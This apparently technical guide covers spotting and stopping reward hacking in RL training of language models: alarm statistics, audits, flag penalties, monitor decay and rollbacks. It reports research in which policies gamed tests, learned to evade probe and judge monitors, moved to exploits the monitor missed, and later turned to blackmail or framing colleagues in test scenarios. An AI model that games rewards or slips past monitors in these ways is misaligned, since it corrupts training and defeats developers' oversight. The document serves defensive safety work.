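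When you know the length of a run, you can set an e-detector's alarm level to limit the chance of any false alarm. By the definition of an e-detector, that chance over 400 steps is at most 400 divided by the alarm level, so a level of 8,000 keeps it to at most 5%. After hacking rises to 5%, the wealth grows by a factor of about 1.43 per step and takes about 25 steps to reach 8,000, compared with 6 steps for the ordinary CUSUM to raise an alarm. Most of the extra delay comes from protecting against clustered flags. If flags barely cluster in healthy runs, CUSUM is the better choice. Shin and colleagues point out that CUSUM has the best possible worst-case delay when the distributions before and after the change are both known.

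They are rarely known, and Li's comparison shows that a detector can then miss most changes. Li calibrated the Page–Hinkley detector, a close relative of CUSUM, on 60 streams without a change. It gave false alarms on only 8% of the healthy test streams, but it also detected a small shift in the judge's scores on only 8% of the streams that had one. The betting test detected the shift on 97%. On a second dataset, Page–Hinkley detected 40% of shifts and the betting test 83%. These streams came from evaluating chatbot answers and summaries, with several hundred observations after each change, so the results are weak evidence of how either method would perform on a reinforcement learning run that goes wrong in 20 steps.

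### Watching many signals at once

A developer might easily plot 20 signals, including flags from several monitors, refusals, answer lengths, entropy and gradient norm. If each has a CUSUM with a false-alarm interval of 12,000 steps and they vary independently, there will be a false alarm about every 600 steps. The chance of at least one false alarm in a healthy 400-step run rises from 3% with one signal to nearly 50% with 20. With the three-deviation rule, false alarms would come about every 17 steps, and people would probably stop reading them.

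The standard correction makes each alarm stricter in proportion to the number of signals. With 20 signals, an e-process's alarm level is multiplied by 20, and the limit for the CUSUM in the example rises from 5 to about 6.9. The higher limit adds only about two steps of delay, because the false-alarm interval grows quickly with the limit. Signals that move together need less correction, so the added delay is probably even shorter.

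Tracking more signals can also lead to earlier detection. Suppose the extra hacks are all in one of eight task types, each with 32 rollouts per step. The hacking share for that type rises from 1% to 33%, and its flag count rises by 5.1 standard deviations. The count over all 256 rollouts rises by only 1.8 standard deviations, as before. Li saw the same effect when quality fell on only one topic. A test that pooled all topics did not detect a mild fall at any of the three sampling rates he tried, but separate tests for each topic did.

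Splitting the alarm by task type makes detection worse when the change is spread evenly, because each of the eight types then moves by only 0.6 standard deviations. A developer can keep the pooled alarm and add one for each task type. By the same arithmetic, using nine alarms instead of one adds less than two steps of delay.

### Estimating what the monitor misses

All of these rules use the flags, so none can reveal a hack that the monitor never flags. People can look for such hacks directly by reading a random sample of unflagged rollouts.

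If a sample of 300 unflagged rollouts contains no hacks, the true rate among unflagged rollouts is below about 1%, with 95% confidence, because a sample that size has a 95% chance of including an exploit that occurs once in a hundred rollouts. In general, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of rollouts in a clean sample. But a run of 400 steps produces 102,400 rollouts, so a 1% rate would still mean about 1,000 hacks, which is more than enough to teach the policy an exploit.

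In the worked example, the monitor misses 30% of hacks, so hacks make up about 0.3% of unflagged rollouts before the rise and 1.6% after it. A sample of 300 unflagged rollouts would contain no hacks 38% of the time before the rise and less than 1% of the time after it. An audit of this size therefore reliably finds an exploit that has already spread but often misses one that is just starting.

The bound also depends on how people draw and read the sample:

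- If the 300 rollouts come evenly from the whole run, only 75 come from the last 100 steps. A clean result then limits the rate in that period to about 4%, and that is where a new exploit is most likely to be.
- Rollouts on the same prompt tend to fail together, so 300 rollouts from 19 prompts carry much less information than 300 from different prompts.
- A reader who notices only half of the hacks doubles the bound, to about 2%.

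An audit can also give a rough estimate of recall. Suppose readers find an average of 1.8 hacks per step among the flagged rollouts, then find three more in a sample of 1,000 unflagged ones. The best estimate of recall is 71%. But because the sample contained only three hacks, the true rate among unflagged rollouts could be anywhere from 0.06% to 0.9%, which puts recall between 46% and 92%. Reading more of the rollouts that scored just under the monitor's threshold, and giving each of them less weight in the estimate, can narrow the range, but only if missed hacks tend to score near the threshold. Rollouts with an exploit that the monitor can't detect at all could score lowest of all.

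Planting known hacks measures the monitor's recall more precisely than random audits do, but only for the kinds of hack planted. The developer puts the hacks among the rollouts that the monitor checks, keeps them out of the update, and counts how many the monitor flags. If it flags 70 of 100, recall on that kind of hack is probably between 60% and 79%. If 1% of rollouts contain hacks, people doing random audits would have to read about 10,000 rollouts to find 100 hacks and get an equally precise estimate.

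Planted hacks are limited to those someone has already thought of, and the monitor's designers have usually thought of the same ones. Recall on planted hacks is therefore more likely to overestimate recall on real hacks than to underestimate it. The monitor may also react to the style of the planted rollouts rather than to the exploit, for example if another model wrote them. Inserting an exploit into one of the policy's own recent solutions should reduce this problem. *RH-Detect* (2026) collects hacks from several research groups and tests whether a detector's performance holds across sources and types of hack. This collection would be a better source of plants than one developer's list, but a policy in training can still find a hack that isn't in any collection.

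A developer can also test the whole alarm system by deliberately adding a flaw to the reward and monitoring the run that follows. The biased judges of Wang, Hao and colleagues allow such a test because the researchers know when each bias took hold. They used these runs to evaluate an AI agent that reads training logs without being told the bias. The agent first compares widely spaced checkpoints, then narrows the search to the period in which the answers changed, and reports an onset step with its evidence. Comparing answers over time matters because one fluent answer with some self-praise looks harmless, and the habit is visible only in contrast with earlier answers. The tests covered one bias at a time, but real rewards may have several.

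Random audits and planted failures work best together. If the monitor flags 90% of planted hacks but readers keep finding unflagged hacks in the random audits, the policy has probably discovered a kind of hack that the planted ones don't cover.

### When the baseline itself moves

A factory sets its control limits while the machine works properly, then looks for departures from that behaviour. But training is meant to change a policy's behaviour, so the expected count of 14.5 flags can become wrong even without any exploitation.

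Suppose the policy starts writing longer solutions with more test code, and the monitor's false positive rate rises from 5% to 7%. The expected count rises to 19.5 with no change in hacking, and the CUSUM gives a false alarm after about 11 steps. No choice of limit can fix this, because the count really has changed.

A fall in recall hides a real rise in hacking. If recall drops to 30%, as it did for the probe in the biography task, while hacking goes from 1% to 5%, the count rises only from 14.5 to 16.0. The CUSUM would then take about 800 steps to raise an alarm, twice the length of the run. The main protection is to repeat the audits and the planted failures during the run.

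Comparing each step with the average of the previous 50, rather than with a fixed baseline, removes many false alarms but also hides slow failures. If hacking rises evenly from 1% to 5% over 100 steps, the expected count is never more than about 0.5 standard deviations above its recent average. That is below the allowance of 0.9, so the CUSUM keeps returning to zero. With a fixed baseline, it would trigger an alarm by about step 75, when hacking had reached 4%.

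A better baseline comes from healthy runs at the same stage of training, such as those Wong and colleagues did on their repaired task. The developer needs several, because healthy runs also vary from seed to seed. For a large run that nobody can repeat, the developer could have the frozen reference policy answer the same prompts and plot the difference between the two policies' flag counts. This removes changes due to the prompts but not changes due to the policy's new style, and it requires generating and checking more rollouts.

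Adjusting the expected flag count for answer length prevents false alarms when longer answers naturally receive more flags. But if the exploit itself makes answers longer, the adjustment removes the signal that would trigger the alarm.

The monitor can also change, especially if it is a commercial model that its provider updates without notice. To detect this, Li has the judge regularly rescore a set of anchors, which are items with fixed human labels. Because the anchors never change, a shift in their scores must come from the judge. With 200 anchors and one rescoring for every five new items, the test detected a real change of model version in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on the other. Detection typically took about 500 items, or about two steps of 256 rollouts.

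In a training run, the anchors would be old rollouts that people have labelled as hacks or harmless. If the flag count rises and the anchor scores haven't changed, the cause is in the policy or the prompts. But stable anchor scores don't show that recall is unchanged, because the anchors contain only the hacks that people knew about when they chose them.

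## Dropping or penalising flagged attempts while training continues

When a monitor flags a rollout, the training software can leave it out of the update or lower its reward instead of stopping the run. The policy keeps everything it has learned so far. But the monitor then influences training, so its mistakes can affect what the policy learns.

### How each response changes the update

In the LeetCode set-up, code that compiles scores 0.5 and code that also passes the tests scores 3.5. Suppose the 16 rollouts on one prompt are two honest solutions, four exploits and ten failures, and the monitor flags three of the exploits and nothing else. The software could respond in any of these ways:

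- Screening removes the flagged rollouts before the software computes the advantages.
- A fixed penalty subtracts the same amount from the reward of every flagged rollout. Wong and colleagues usually subtracted 3, which cancels the reward for passing the tests. Setting the reward of a flagged rollout to zero, as Xiaomi has done, has much the same effect.
- A proportional penalty has no threshold. It multiplies the monitor's score, from 0 to 1, by a constant and subtracts the result from every rollout's reward.

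The table gives the resulting advantages. The proportional penalty uses a constant of 3 and invented scores: 0.9 for the flagged exploits, 0.4 for the missed one, 0.2 for the honest solutions, 0.1 for half of the failures and 0.3 for the other half.

| Rollouts | No response | Screening | Fixed penalty of 3 | Fixed penalty of 6 | Proportional penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 honest solutions | 1.29 | 1.83 | 2.08 | 1.63 | 2.10 |
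| 1 missed exploit | 1.29 | 1.83 | 2.08 | 1.63 | 1.55 |
| 3 flagged exploits | 1.29 | none | −0.48 | −1.63 | 0.19 |
| 10 failures | −0.77 | −0.55 | −0.48 | 0 | −0.36 or −0.90 |
| Sum over the exploits | 5.16 | 1.83 | 0.64 | −3.27 | 2.11 |

The last row roughly measures the push towards overwriting the tests. Screening cuts it by about two thirds but can never make it negative, because a screened rollout doesn't push the policy away from anything. A fixed penalty of 3 gives a flagged exploit the same reward as a failure, but the missed exploit still outweighs the three flagged ones, so the policy moves slightly towards exploiting. Doubling the penalty moves the policy away from exploiting. In every column, the missed exploit is reinforced more strongly than it would be without a monitor.

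The responses also differ in how much the policy can learn about the monitor. With a fixed penalty of 3, a missed exploit has an advantage 2.56 higher than a flagged one, so the update reinforces whatever made the monitor miss it. A penalty of 6 widens the gap to 3.27. Screening gives the policy no signal against the flagged exploits, and the missed one is the only exploit it is trained to imitate. The proportional penalty reveals the most about the monitor, since two equally wrong answers get different advantages purely because of their monitor scores.

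### Why the first monitors failed

Wong and colleagues tested these responses on the coding task and two others, with ten runs per setting. In the medical task, the policy answers patients who suggest their own diagnoses, half of which are wrong. Agreeing with a physician's reference answer earns 1.0, but agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion earns 0.5. In the biography task, the reward weights detail twice as heavily as correctness.

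One monitor was a probe trained on material unrelated to the task. The other was a judge, Qwen3-235B, whose prompt described reward hacking in general without mentioning the loophole. Both had thresholds intended to give a false positive rate of about 5%. In the coding task, most runs still hacked under a fixed penalty based on either monitor. Policies trained with the judge ended up slightly better at the real problems than the starting model, and those trained with the probe ended up slightly worse. Training on the repaired task gave far better results than training with either monitor.

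For comparison, the researchers simulated monitors by flipping a random 10%, 30% or 50% of the true labels. Random errors have no pattern for a policy to exploit. The simulated monitors with 90% and 70% accuracy did at least as well as the real ones, although the probe was 76% accurate on labelled coding solutions and the judge was 86% accurate.

Expected rewards explain part of this. When hacking typically took off, the policy was solving about 35% of problems. With a 90% accurate monitor and a penalty of 3, the averages are

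hacking: 0.5 + 3 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

trying to solve the problem: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

so honest attempts pay better. (The 1.25 assumes that the monitor wrongly flags a tenth of all honest attempts. If it flagged only correct ones, the figure would be about 1.45.)

The same calculation for the other monitors uses their measured recall and false positive rates:

| Monitor | Recall | False positive rate | Hacking | Honest attempt, 35% solved | Honest attempt, never solved |
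|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 | 0.20 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 | −0.40 |
| Judge | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 | 0.40 |
| Probe | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 | 0.21 |

With the real monitors, hacking earned at least as much reward as honest work before the policy had learned anything about them. Part of the 90% monitor's advantage therefore comes from its higher recall, which a comparison of overall accuracy does not show. The 70% monitor is better evidence that random errors are less harmful, because it did no worse than the real monitors even though hacking earned more than twice as much reward as honest work under it. But most runs with the real monitors still led to hacking, so matching them is a modest result.

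The last column matters because GRPO compares rollouts on the same prompt. On a problem that the policy never solves, a hack beats an honest attempt under all four monitors. To reverse this, the penalty has to exceed

3 / (recall − false positive rate)

which is 3.75 for the 90% monitor, about 4.7 for the judge and about 7.2 for the probe. A developer can work this out before training, though only for recall as it stands at the start. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) also found that recall was decisive. Policies trained with GRPO became significantly deceptive when the recall of the lie detector used to label the training data fell to around 60%.

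### Monitors get worse during training

A monitor's recall seldom stays the same during training. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, policies learned to produce hacks that the probes and judges missed, and Baker and colleagues had found much the same with a monitor of written reasoning. A monitor's accuracy before training therefore poorly predicted its performance during training. GLM 5.1 and Qwen3-235B had almost identical accuracy (85% and 86%) and recall (both 67%) on the labelled solutions, but policies trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for Qwen3-235B. More capable judges generally lost less accuracy. Letting the judge reason before scoring helped Qwen3-235B but hurt GLM 5.1.

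Keeping a second judge out of training gives limited protection. In three runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%, while the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34% on the same rollouts. A drop in flags from both judges is therefore weak evidence that hacking has stopped.

A monitor can also deteriorate without any visible hacking. In one run, a probe with a low threshold flagged about 60% of rollouts at the start, all of them false positives. By step 400 it flagged almost nothing, and the policy had never begun to hack. The probe's recall on a fixed set of labelled hacks had dropped from 89% to 48%, so it would have missed about half of the cases if the policy had discovered the exploit later. The run would look like a complete success on a dashboard, but repeating the recall test on each checkpoint, with activations from the current model, would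 reveal the loss.

A probe trained on actual exploits from three unmonitored runs did much better. When the researchers repeated those runs with the probe as a penalty, none of them hacked. The probe also suppressed hacking on seven new seeds, although those policies showed signs of learning to evade it. This test used medium-difficulty problems, so the probe's task was easier than the others'. The result still suggests that rollouts from a failed run are worth keeping, because they can be used to train the monitor for the next one.

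### How strong the response should be

Wong and colleagues compared settings by the average penalty relative to the rest of the reward over the first 20 steps. Heavier penalties were correlated with less hacking (−0.65) and, much more weakly, with more evasion of the probe (magnitude 0.24). Light penalties did not help. At a threshold that flagged under 1% of harmless solutions, the probe caught only 13% of hacks, so an exploit would still have earned about 3.1 on average.

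Very strong penalties caused a different failure. With a proportional penalty at twice the usual weight, 40% of runs degenerated, meaning the policy wrote almost only wrong answers. The average penalty was then close to the reward for a correct answer, so the policy was mainly learning to avoid the monitor's penalty. Only 12 of the 670 runs overall degenerated. The researchers count these runs as hacking, although a developer who watched only the hacking rate would have considered them successful.

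By the researchers' measure, screening kept the policy from learning to evade the probe, though some runs still hacked using exploits the probe already missed. Screening did not have this benefit when the monitor was a language model judge. The researchers therefore recommend screening with probes and using a stronger judge when the monitor is a language model.

Screening can fail even with perfect labels. When the software removed every true hack, 4 of 10 runs still ended up hacking, because a rollout counts as a hack only if it overwrites the tests *and* fails the real ones. A rollout that overwrites the tests and solves the problem counts as correct, so it stays in the update with its full reward of 3.5 and makes overwriting more common. The policy then overwrites the tests on problems it can't solve. A monitor used for screening should therefore flag every attempt to tamper with the tests,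 whether or not it affected the result.

### Easier problems

Using easier problems reduced hacking with and without a monitor. The starting model scored 20% on the hard set, 38% on a medium one and 49% on an easy one. Without a monitor, all runs on the hard set hacked, compared with 60% on the easy set. Wong and colleagues extended the easy runs from 400 to 800 steps and the hacking rates hardly changed, so the easier problems were not just delaying hacking. Even among runs that did hack, those on the easy set finished about 4 points better on the same test problems.

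The expected rewards suggest one reason. If the policy solves 49% of problems and the monitor is 90% accurate, an honest attempt earns an average reward of 1.67, while a hack still earns 0.8. A developer can't always replace hard problems with easier ones, since the run may be meant to train the policy on the hard ones, but could mix in easier problems or introduce the hard ones later.

### Better designs in the medical and biography tasks

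Wong and colleagues then lowered the monitor threshold and used easier problems, along with either screening for the probe or a stronger judge. In the medical task, the original probe penalty had not reduced hacking. The improved version cut hacking by 22.4 percentage points, to the level of training on the repaired task, and lowered performance by only 1.2 points. The improved judge cut hacking by 23.2 points without lowering performance.

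The medical probe was crude even after these changes. At its new threshold it caught 75% of hacks on labelled examples, up from 18%, but it also flagged 48% of harmless answers, so screening with it discarded about half of the honest rollouts. Performance fell surprisingly little, though it might fall more on a task where correct answers are rare. The researchers also chose the threshold with labelled hacks from the same task, which a developer facing an unknown exploit would not have.

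In the biography task, the improved judge eliminated hacking, a reduction of 86.2 points, while the improved probe reduced it by only 9 points. The probe's recall fell to about 30% during training. In testing, it flagged 32% of harmless biographies at the same threshold, so if that rate held during training, it flagged hacks no more often than harmless biographies. Screening and easier subjects slightly worsened the probe's results.

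Eliminating the hack did not fully restore the intended behaviour. A biography counted as a hack if under 20% of its claims were correct and its detail score was above 0.7. With the improved judge, 32% of claims were correct, compared with 11% without a monitor and 23% before training. Fixing the weights in the reward improved accuracy more than the best monitor did, with 49% of claims correct after training.

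The claims for these methods have become more modest over time. The group's first coding experiments, from December 2025, used three seeds and 200 steps. A probe-based penalty stopped hacking in every run, and penalties looked more effective than screening. The probe had been trained on real hacks on similar problems, which probably explains much of its success. A workshop version, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, reported that the best interventions matched training without a loophole and caused no significant rise in hacking. In the abstract they submitted to ICML 2026, Wong and colleagues claimed that hacking fell from 70–100% to 0% in the medical and biography tasks. In the latest version, they claim only that some interventions reduced hacking to its level before training, and that none eliminated it without affecting performance.

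### Hacks that the monitor can't see

All these experiments had one known loophole per task. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles with three kinds of exploit, using a monitor that detected every instance of one kind and none of the others. A penalty eliminated the detectable kind, but the policy then used another kind in about 26% of rollouts, whatever the size of the penalty. By the end the monitor flagged nothing, so a developer who relied on it would have thought the policy was honest.

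Their alternative, GRAFT, uses the monitor without changing the reward:

1. Add two sets of new parameters, called "retain" and "forget", to a frozen model.
2. Let an unflagged rollout update both sets.
3. Let a flagged rollout update only the forget set, with double strength.
4. Delete the forget set after training.

Since flagged exploits keep their full reward, the policy gains nothing by switching to ones the monitor can't detect. During training it used the detectable exploit in up to 38% of rollouts. After the deletion it hacked in 1.6%, compared with 4.7% before training. When every rollout updated both sets, it still hacked in about 22% after the deletion, so most of the reduction depended on the monitor's labels.

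If the policy stops producing honest solutions altogether, GRAFT's retain set offers nothing to learn from. Some useful skill may also end up in the forget set and disappear with it. Ward and colleagues chose tasks where they knew penalties would fail, and their monitors were simple rules. GRAFT is designed to let flagged hacking spread during training, so an alarm based on the flag count would need a different baseline.

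### When to carry on and when to halt

Penalties work best on a known exploit that a program can recognise reliably. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which introduced these arithmetic puzzles, applied a flat penalty to each rollout that had actually hacked. Hacking stayed below 20% and the true reward kept improving. But if the developer knows the exploit that well, repairing the task is usually better. A penalty is more useful when a repair would take days or when the exploit is a matter of degree, like flattery.

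When the monitor is imperfect, it is reasonable to continue training if the number of flagged attempts is falling, an independent score such as performance on hidden tests is rising, and the monitor's recall on labelled hacks is steady. A fall in flags is not enough by itself, because flags also fall when the monitor gets worse or the policy switches to an exploit the monitor doesn't detect. If flags and the share of correct answers fall together, the run may be degenerating, and the developer should halt it.

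A rising flag count means something different when flagged attempts are penalised than when they are dropped. A penalty should make flagged behaviour less common, so a sustained rise shows that either the penalty is too small or the false positive rate has gone up. Reading 20 flagged rollouts should show which. If they contain more hacks than before, hacking still increases the policy's reward despite the penalty, and further updates will probably make hacking more common.

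Under screening, a rise is less alarming at first because the software keeps most hacks out of the update. But this protection weakens as hacking spreads. For the monitor in the previous section, with a recall of 70% and a false positive rate of 5%, a step of 256 rollouts would look like this:

| Share of rollouts that hack | Flagged | Left in the update | Hacks among those left |
|---|---|---|---|
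| 1% | 14 | 242 | 0.3% |
| 5% | 21 | 235 | 1.6% |
| 20% | 46 | 210 | 7% |
| 50% | 96 | 160 | 24% |
| 80% | 146 | 110 | 56% |

When 5% of rollouts are hacks, about four hacks enter each update instead of 13, which gives people time to read the flagged rollouts. At 80%, the update is less than half its normal size and is mostly hacks. If hacking spreads by 2.5 percentage points per step, the run goes from the second row to the third in six steps. A sensible rule would be to start reading as soon as the CUSUM alarm goes off, and to halt if the flagged rollouts are real hacks and the count is still rising five steps later. The five-step wait is a guess based on that rate of spread. A developer could test the rule first on a small run with a planted loophole.

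## Freezing, rolling back and restarting a run

A halt can be as small as one skipped update or as large as the end of a project. From mildest to most severe, the options are:

| Response | What survives | What the developer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Reject one update | All earlier training | Some or all of the learning from one batch |
| Freeze | Everything the policy has learned, including any exploit | Training time |
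| Roll back | Training up to the chosen checkpoint | All later training, useful or not |
| Repair and restart | The same, in a task without the known loophole | The same, plus the time for the repair |
| Abandon | Checkpoints, rollouts and logs | The rest of the planned training |

### Rejecting one update

Training software can reject an update without waiting for a person. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) built such a check into TRPO, a general method for training policies. Each update works as follows:

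1. Find the direction in which changing the weights should improve the reward most for a given KL divergence from the current policy.
2. Use an approximation to find the longest step in that direction that should stay within a KL limit.
3. Measure the expected improvement and the KL divergence on the collected rollouts, this time without the approximation.
4. If there is no improvement or the KL divergence exceeds the limit, shorten the step and measure again.

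OpenAI's tutorial *Trust Region Policy Optimization* gives a formula in which the step on retry *j* is the first step multiplied by α^*j*, where α is between 0 and 1. With α at 0.5, the third retry is an eighth as long as the first attempt. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that the software keeps the old policy if no step length passes the check. Without this check, TRPO occasionally took a large step that ruined the policy.

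Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is simpler. It makes many small gradient steps on each batch and clips the importance ratios, as GRPO does. Clipping removes the incentive to move far from the old policy but doesn't prevent it, so some implementations add a KL limit. The implementation in OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization* makes up to 80 gradient steps per batch and stops early if the mean KL divergence from the old policy passes a threshold. The default target is 0.01 nats.

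Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.ppo.ppo* contains a similar rule. Before each gradient step, the software uses the k3 estimator to estimate the KL divergence on a small part of the batch. If the estimate exceeds 1.5 times the target, it skips that step and the rest of the update. The rule is off unless the developer sets a target.

This rule is weaker than TRPO's check because it keeps the gradient steps already taken. With the default settings and one copy of the environment, an update has 320 gradient steps, and if the limit stops it at the 200th, the first 199 stay in the weights. The first step is always applied, since the policy hasn't changed yet and the estimate is zero. A run that makes only one gradient step per batch would therefore never trigger the rule, however large that step was.

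Some checks catch only outright numerical failure. *dp actor*, a file from the verl library for training language models, skips an update if the gradient norm is not finite, but it would clip a gradient with a norm of a million and apply the update.

These checks are not much use against a learned exploit, because each compares the policy with the one from just before the update. Even if no update may change the policy by more than 0.01 nats per answer, an exploit could go from 0.1% of rollouts to half of them in about 11 updates. Detecting this requires comparing the policy with the fixed reference policy, which would by then be at least 2.8 nats away.

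### What a freeze leaves behind

A frozen model keeps behaving as it did when the developer stopped the updates. If half of its rollouts overwrote the tests then, half will still do so the next day. Freezing prevents the exploit from becoming more frequent and gives investigators a fixed model to study, but it doesn't remove the exploit. If the model is serving users, the developer also has to replace it with an earlier checkpoint.

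The software may also still hold rollouts from the suspect policy. In the asynchronous set-up described in nano-verl's *Recipe*, the policy generates the next batch while the software trains on the current one, so a batch will usually be waiting or half finished when an alarm goes off. Those rollouts are useful evidence, but the developer should keep them out of later updates, especially after a rollback. If the software recalculates the old probabilities with the restored weights, every importance ratio starts at 1, and the update reinforces the queued exploits as if the restored policy had produced them.

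After a rollback, reusing data collected since the checkpoint can help when the data is sound. In *Learning to Fold*, Larchenko (2026) trained a policy to control a clothes-folding robot. Four times he went back to a checkpoint from a few days earlier and continued training on everything collected since, including rollouts from the newer checkpoints. He found that this reliably freed the policy from habits it was stuck in. His system came first of 62 teams in the simulated round of a competition. However, he calls his account a case study and didn't test the rollbacks separately.

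The same procedure would be a bad way to recover from reward hacking, because the restored policy would relearn the exploit from the old data. Larchenko's software loads examples with a high advantage more often, in proportion to e^*A*, with the advantage *A* limited to between −2 and 2. An exploit with an advantage of 2 would be loaded about 55 times as often as a failure with an advantage of −2.

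### What an investigation costs

When an alarm goes off, the developer can halt the run while people investigate or let it continue and save checkpoints. The comparison below is a calculation for an invented run, not a published result. A training step takes 10 minutes and the investigation takes two hours, or 12 steps. (nano-verl lists 749, presumably seconds, for a step with a 7-billion-parameter model, so 10 minutes is realistic.)

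| | Alarm is true | Alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | 12 steps idle | 12 steps idle |
| Continue | 12 steps discarded | Nothing lost |

If the alarm is true, the developer also loses the training since the last clean checkpoint, whether the run halts or continues. Apart from that, halting loses 12 steps and continuing loses 12*p* on average, where *p* is the probability that the alarm is true. If the alarm is right half the time, continuing loses 6 steps. The two options are equal only when the alarm is certain to be true, so continuing is never worse in machine time alone, provided that the clean checkpoints survive. The first thing to do after an alarm is therefore to copy the older checkpoints somewhere safe before the software deletes them.

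This result can reverse when rollouts reach real people or systems. If the run serves live users at 256 answers per step, and half of those answers are exploits, about 1,500 people would receive a bad answer during the 12 steps before the investigation ended. If the policy can act on real systems, a single rollout may delete files or attack another company's computers, and restoring old weights would not undo the damage. Harm of this sort led to the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026.

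Continuing is also risky if the monitor's flags affect the reward, because the policy may learn to avoid being flagged over 12 more steps. The number of flags would then fall, and the investigators might conclude that the alarm was false and keep the weights. They could avoid this mistake by judging the alarm only from rollouts collected before it went off. The developer could also stop penalising flagged rollouts during the investigation, but the exploit would then spread faster.

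Finally, a halt costs less if the machines have something else to do. They could run another experiment, or test the saved checkpoints to find out when the behaviour began. If other work recovers a share *v* of the machine time, and each further step of a bad run does harm worth *h* steps of training, halting is the better choice when

*p* (1 + *h*) > 1 − *v*

If bad steps do no harm and half the time lost to a halt is recovered, halting is justified only when the alarm is more likely true than false. If each bad step does harm equivalent to losing four steps, a 10% chance that the alarm is true is enough. Nobody can reliably estimate the harm from an agent with access to real systems, so even a weak alarm is a good reason to halt such a run. It is reasonable to let a run on LeetCode problems in a sealed environment continue for two hours.

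Before deciding, the developer can also read a batch of flagged rollouts to improve the estimate of *p*. If that takes 20 minutes, it uses up two of the 12 steps.

### Restoring the whole training state

A rollback has to restore the optimiser's state as well as the weights. Most training software uses an optimiser that keeps a running average of recent gradients and moves the weights along that average. If the developer restores only the weights, the average still points towards the exploit. With a common decay rate of 0.9 per step, about a third of it remains after ten steps.

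*Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a more complete rollback. Each checkpoint stores the weights, optimiser state, learning-rate schedule state and step counter, together with a score on development problems. The method trains with one auxiliary reward at a time. When it retires a reward, it restores all four from the checkpoint that scored highest while that reward was in use. It deliberately does not roll back the settings that control which auxiliary reward is active, so training continues with the next one. This rollback is triggered by a planned change rather than an alarm, but a developer who restores a checkpoint after reward hacking also needs to keep the corrected reward code, because restoring the old code would bring back the loophole.

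Restarting a run also requires a record of its position in the data, which shows which prompts it has already used. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) lists this record among the things needed to recover from a hardware failure. The developer would want a crashed run to continue exactly as before, but after reward hacking may prefer to change the order of the prompts, or leave out those on which the exploit first appeared until someone has checked them.

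### How far back to go

The number of training steps a rollback discards is

detection delay + steps trained during the investigation + steps from the last clean checkpoint to the start of the failure

If failures are equally likely to start at any step, the last term averages about half the checkpoint spacing and is at most about the full spacing. The table continues the invented example. The 6-step delay is CUSUM's for a jump in hacking from 1% to 5%, and the 100-step delay comes from the checkpoint example in the first section.

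| Detection delay | Checkpoint spacing | Discarded if the run halts at the alarm | Discarded if it continues for 12 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 11 on average, 16 at most | 23 on average, 28 at most |
| 6 | 50 | 31 on average, 56 at most | 43 on average, 68 at most |
| 100 | 10 | 105 on average, 110 at most | 117 on average, 122 at most |
| 100 | 50 | 125 on average, 150 at most | 137 on average, 162 at most |

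At 10 minutes per step, the worst case in the table loses 27 hours of training. Saving checkpoints more often greatly reduces the lost training time when the alarm is fast, but makes little difference when it is slow.

Frequent checkpoints slow reinforcement learning less than they slow pre-training. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025), which is about hardware faults, notes that a pre-training step takes only seconds, so developers save every few tens or hundreds of steps. In reinforcement learning, generating the rollouts takes much longer, and saving after every step avoids regenerating them. In asynchronous training, the policy can also keep generating rollouts while the trainer saves.

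Storage is the main limit on how many checkpoints a run can keep. A 7-billion-parameter model with its optimiser state takes up roughly 100 gigabytes in a common format, so 400 checkpoints would need about 40 terabytes. Keeping only the checkpoints from the last 20 steps and from every tenth step before that would reduce the total to about 6 terabytes.

The harder problem is deciding when the failure started. *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable* (2026) describes a model that searches for documents to answer biomedical questions, with GPT-4o-mini checking its answers as part of the reward. In one run, the failure unfolded over about 90 steps:

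- The checker's reward levelled off near its maximum around step 50.
- Answers became very short around step 60.
- The model began to avoid searching around step 110.
- Its language drifted around step 140.

At step 140, a developer whose only alarm was for language would have started looking for a clean checkpoint. With a checkpoint every 50 steps, the one from step 100 already gives the short answers and the one from step 50 is doubtful, which leaves the starting model. None of these changes occurred with a weaker checker, but the reward also stayed lower.

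Testing the saved checkpoints is a safer way to find where a failure began than counting back from the alarm. If the failure only grew worse over time, the developer can test the middle checkpoint first, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. With 40 checkpoints, this finds the start after testing about six of them. Each checkpoint should be run on hidden tests and the fixed prompt set, and someone should read a sample of its rollouts. A checkpoint that hacks in 1% of rollouts may look clean in a small sample. The nearest checkpoint is not always far enough back, as the K2 Team found with loss spikes.

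### Side effects that a patch may leave

Repairing the loophole and continuing from the current weights may not be enough, because learning to hack may have changed the model in other ways too. Further training would probably remove the exploit itself, since it would no longer earn reward. Continuing would also keep useful training that rolling back throws away.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested this with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They took 103 programming problems and made the tests incorrect, so honest solutions would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by hard-coding the expected outputs, and the prompt hinted at both tricks. Most runs lasted 24 steps. At several points, they measured the model's behaviour in situations unrelated to the exploit. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop its company from installing a system that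 would detect misaligned behaviour. In another, it could gain more influence by framing a human colleague for breaking financial rules. An automated auditor also tested it in 101 other scenarios.

Misaligned behaviour rose only in runs that learned to hack the tests, and it rose as the hacking became more frequent. By the end, these runs exploited the tests in nearly every rollout. The misaligned behaviour appeared during the same few steps as the exploit, so a successful alarm leaves little time to halt updates before the model has changed.

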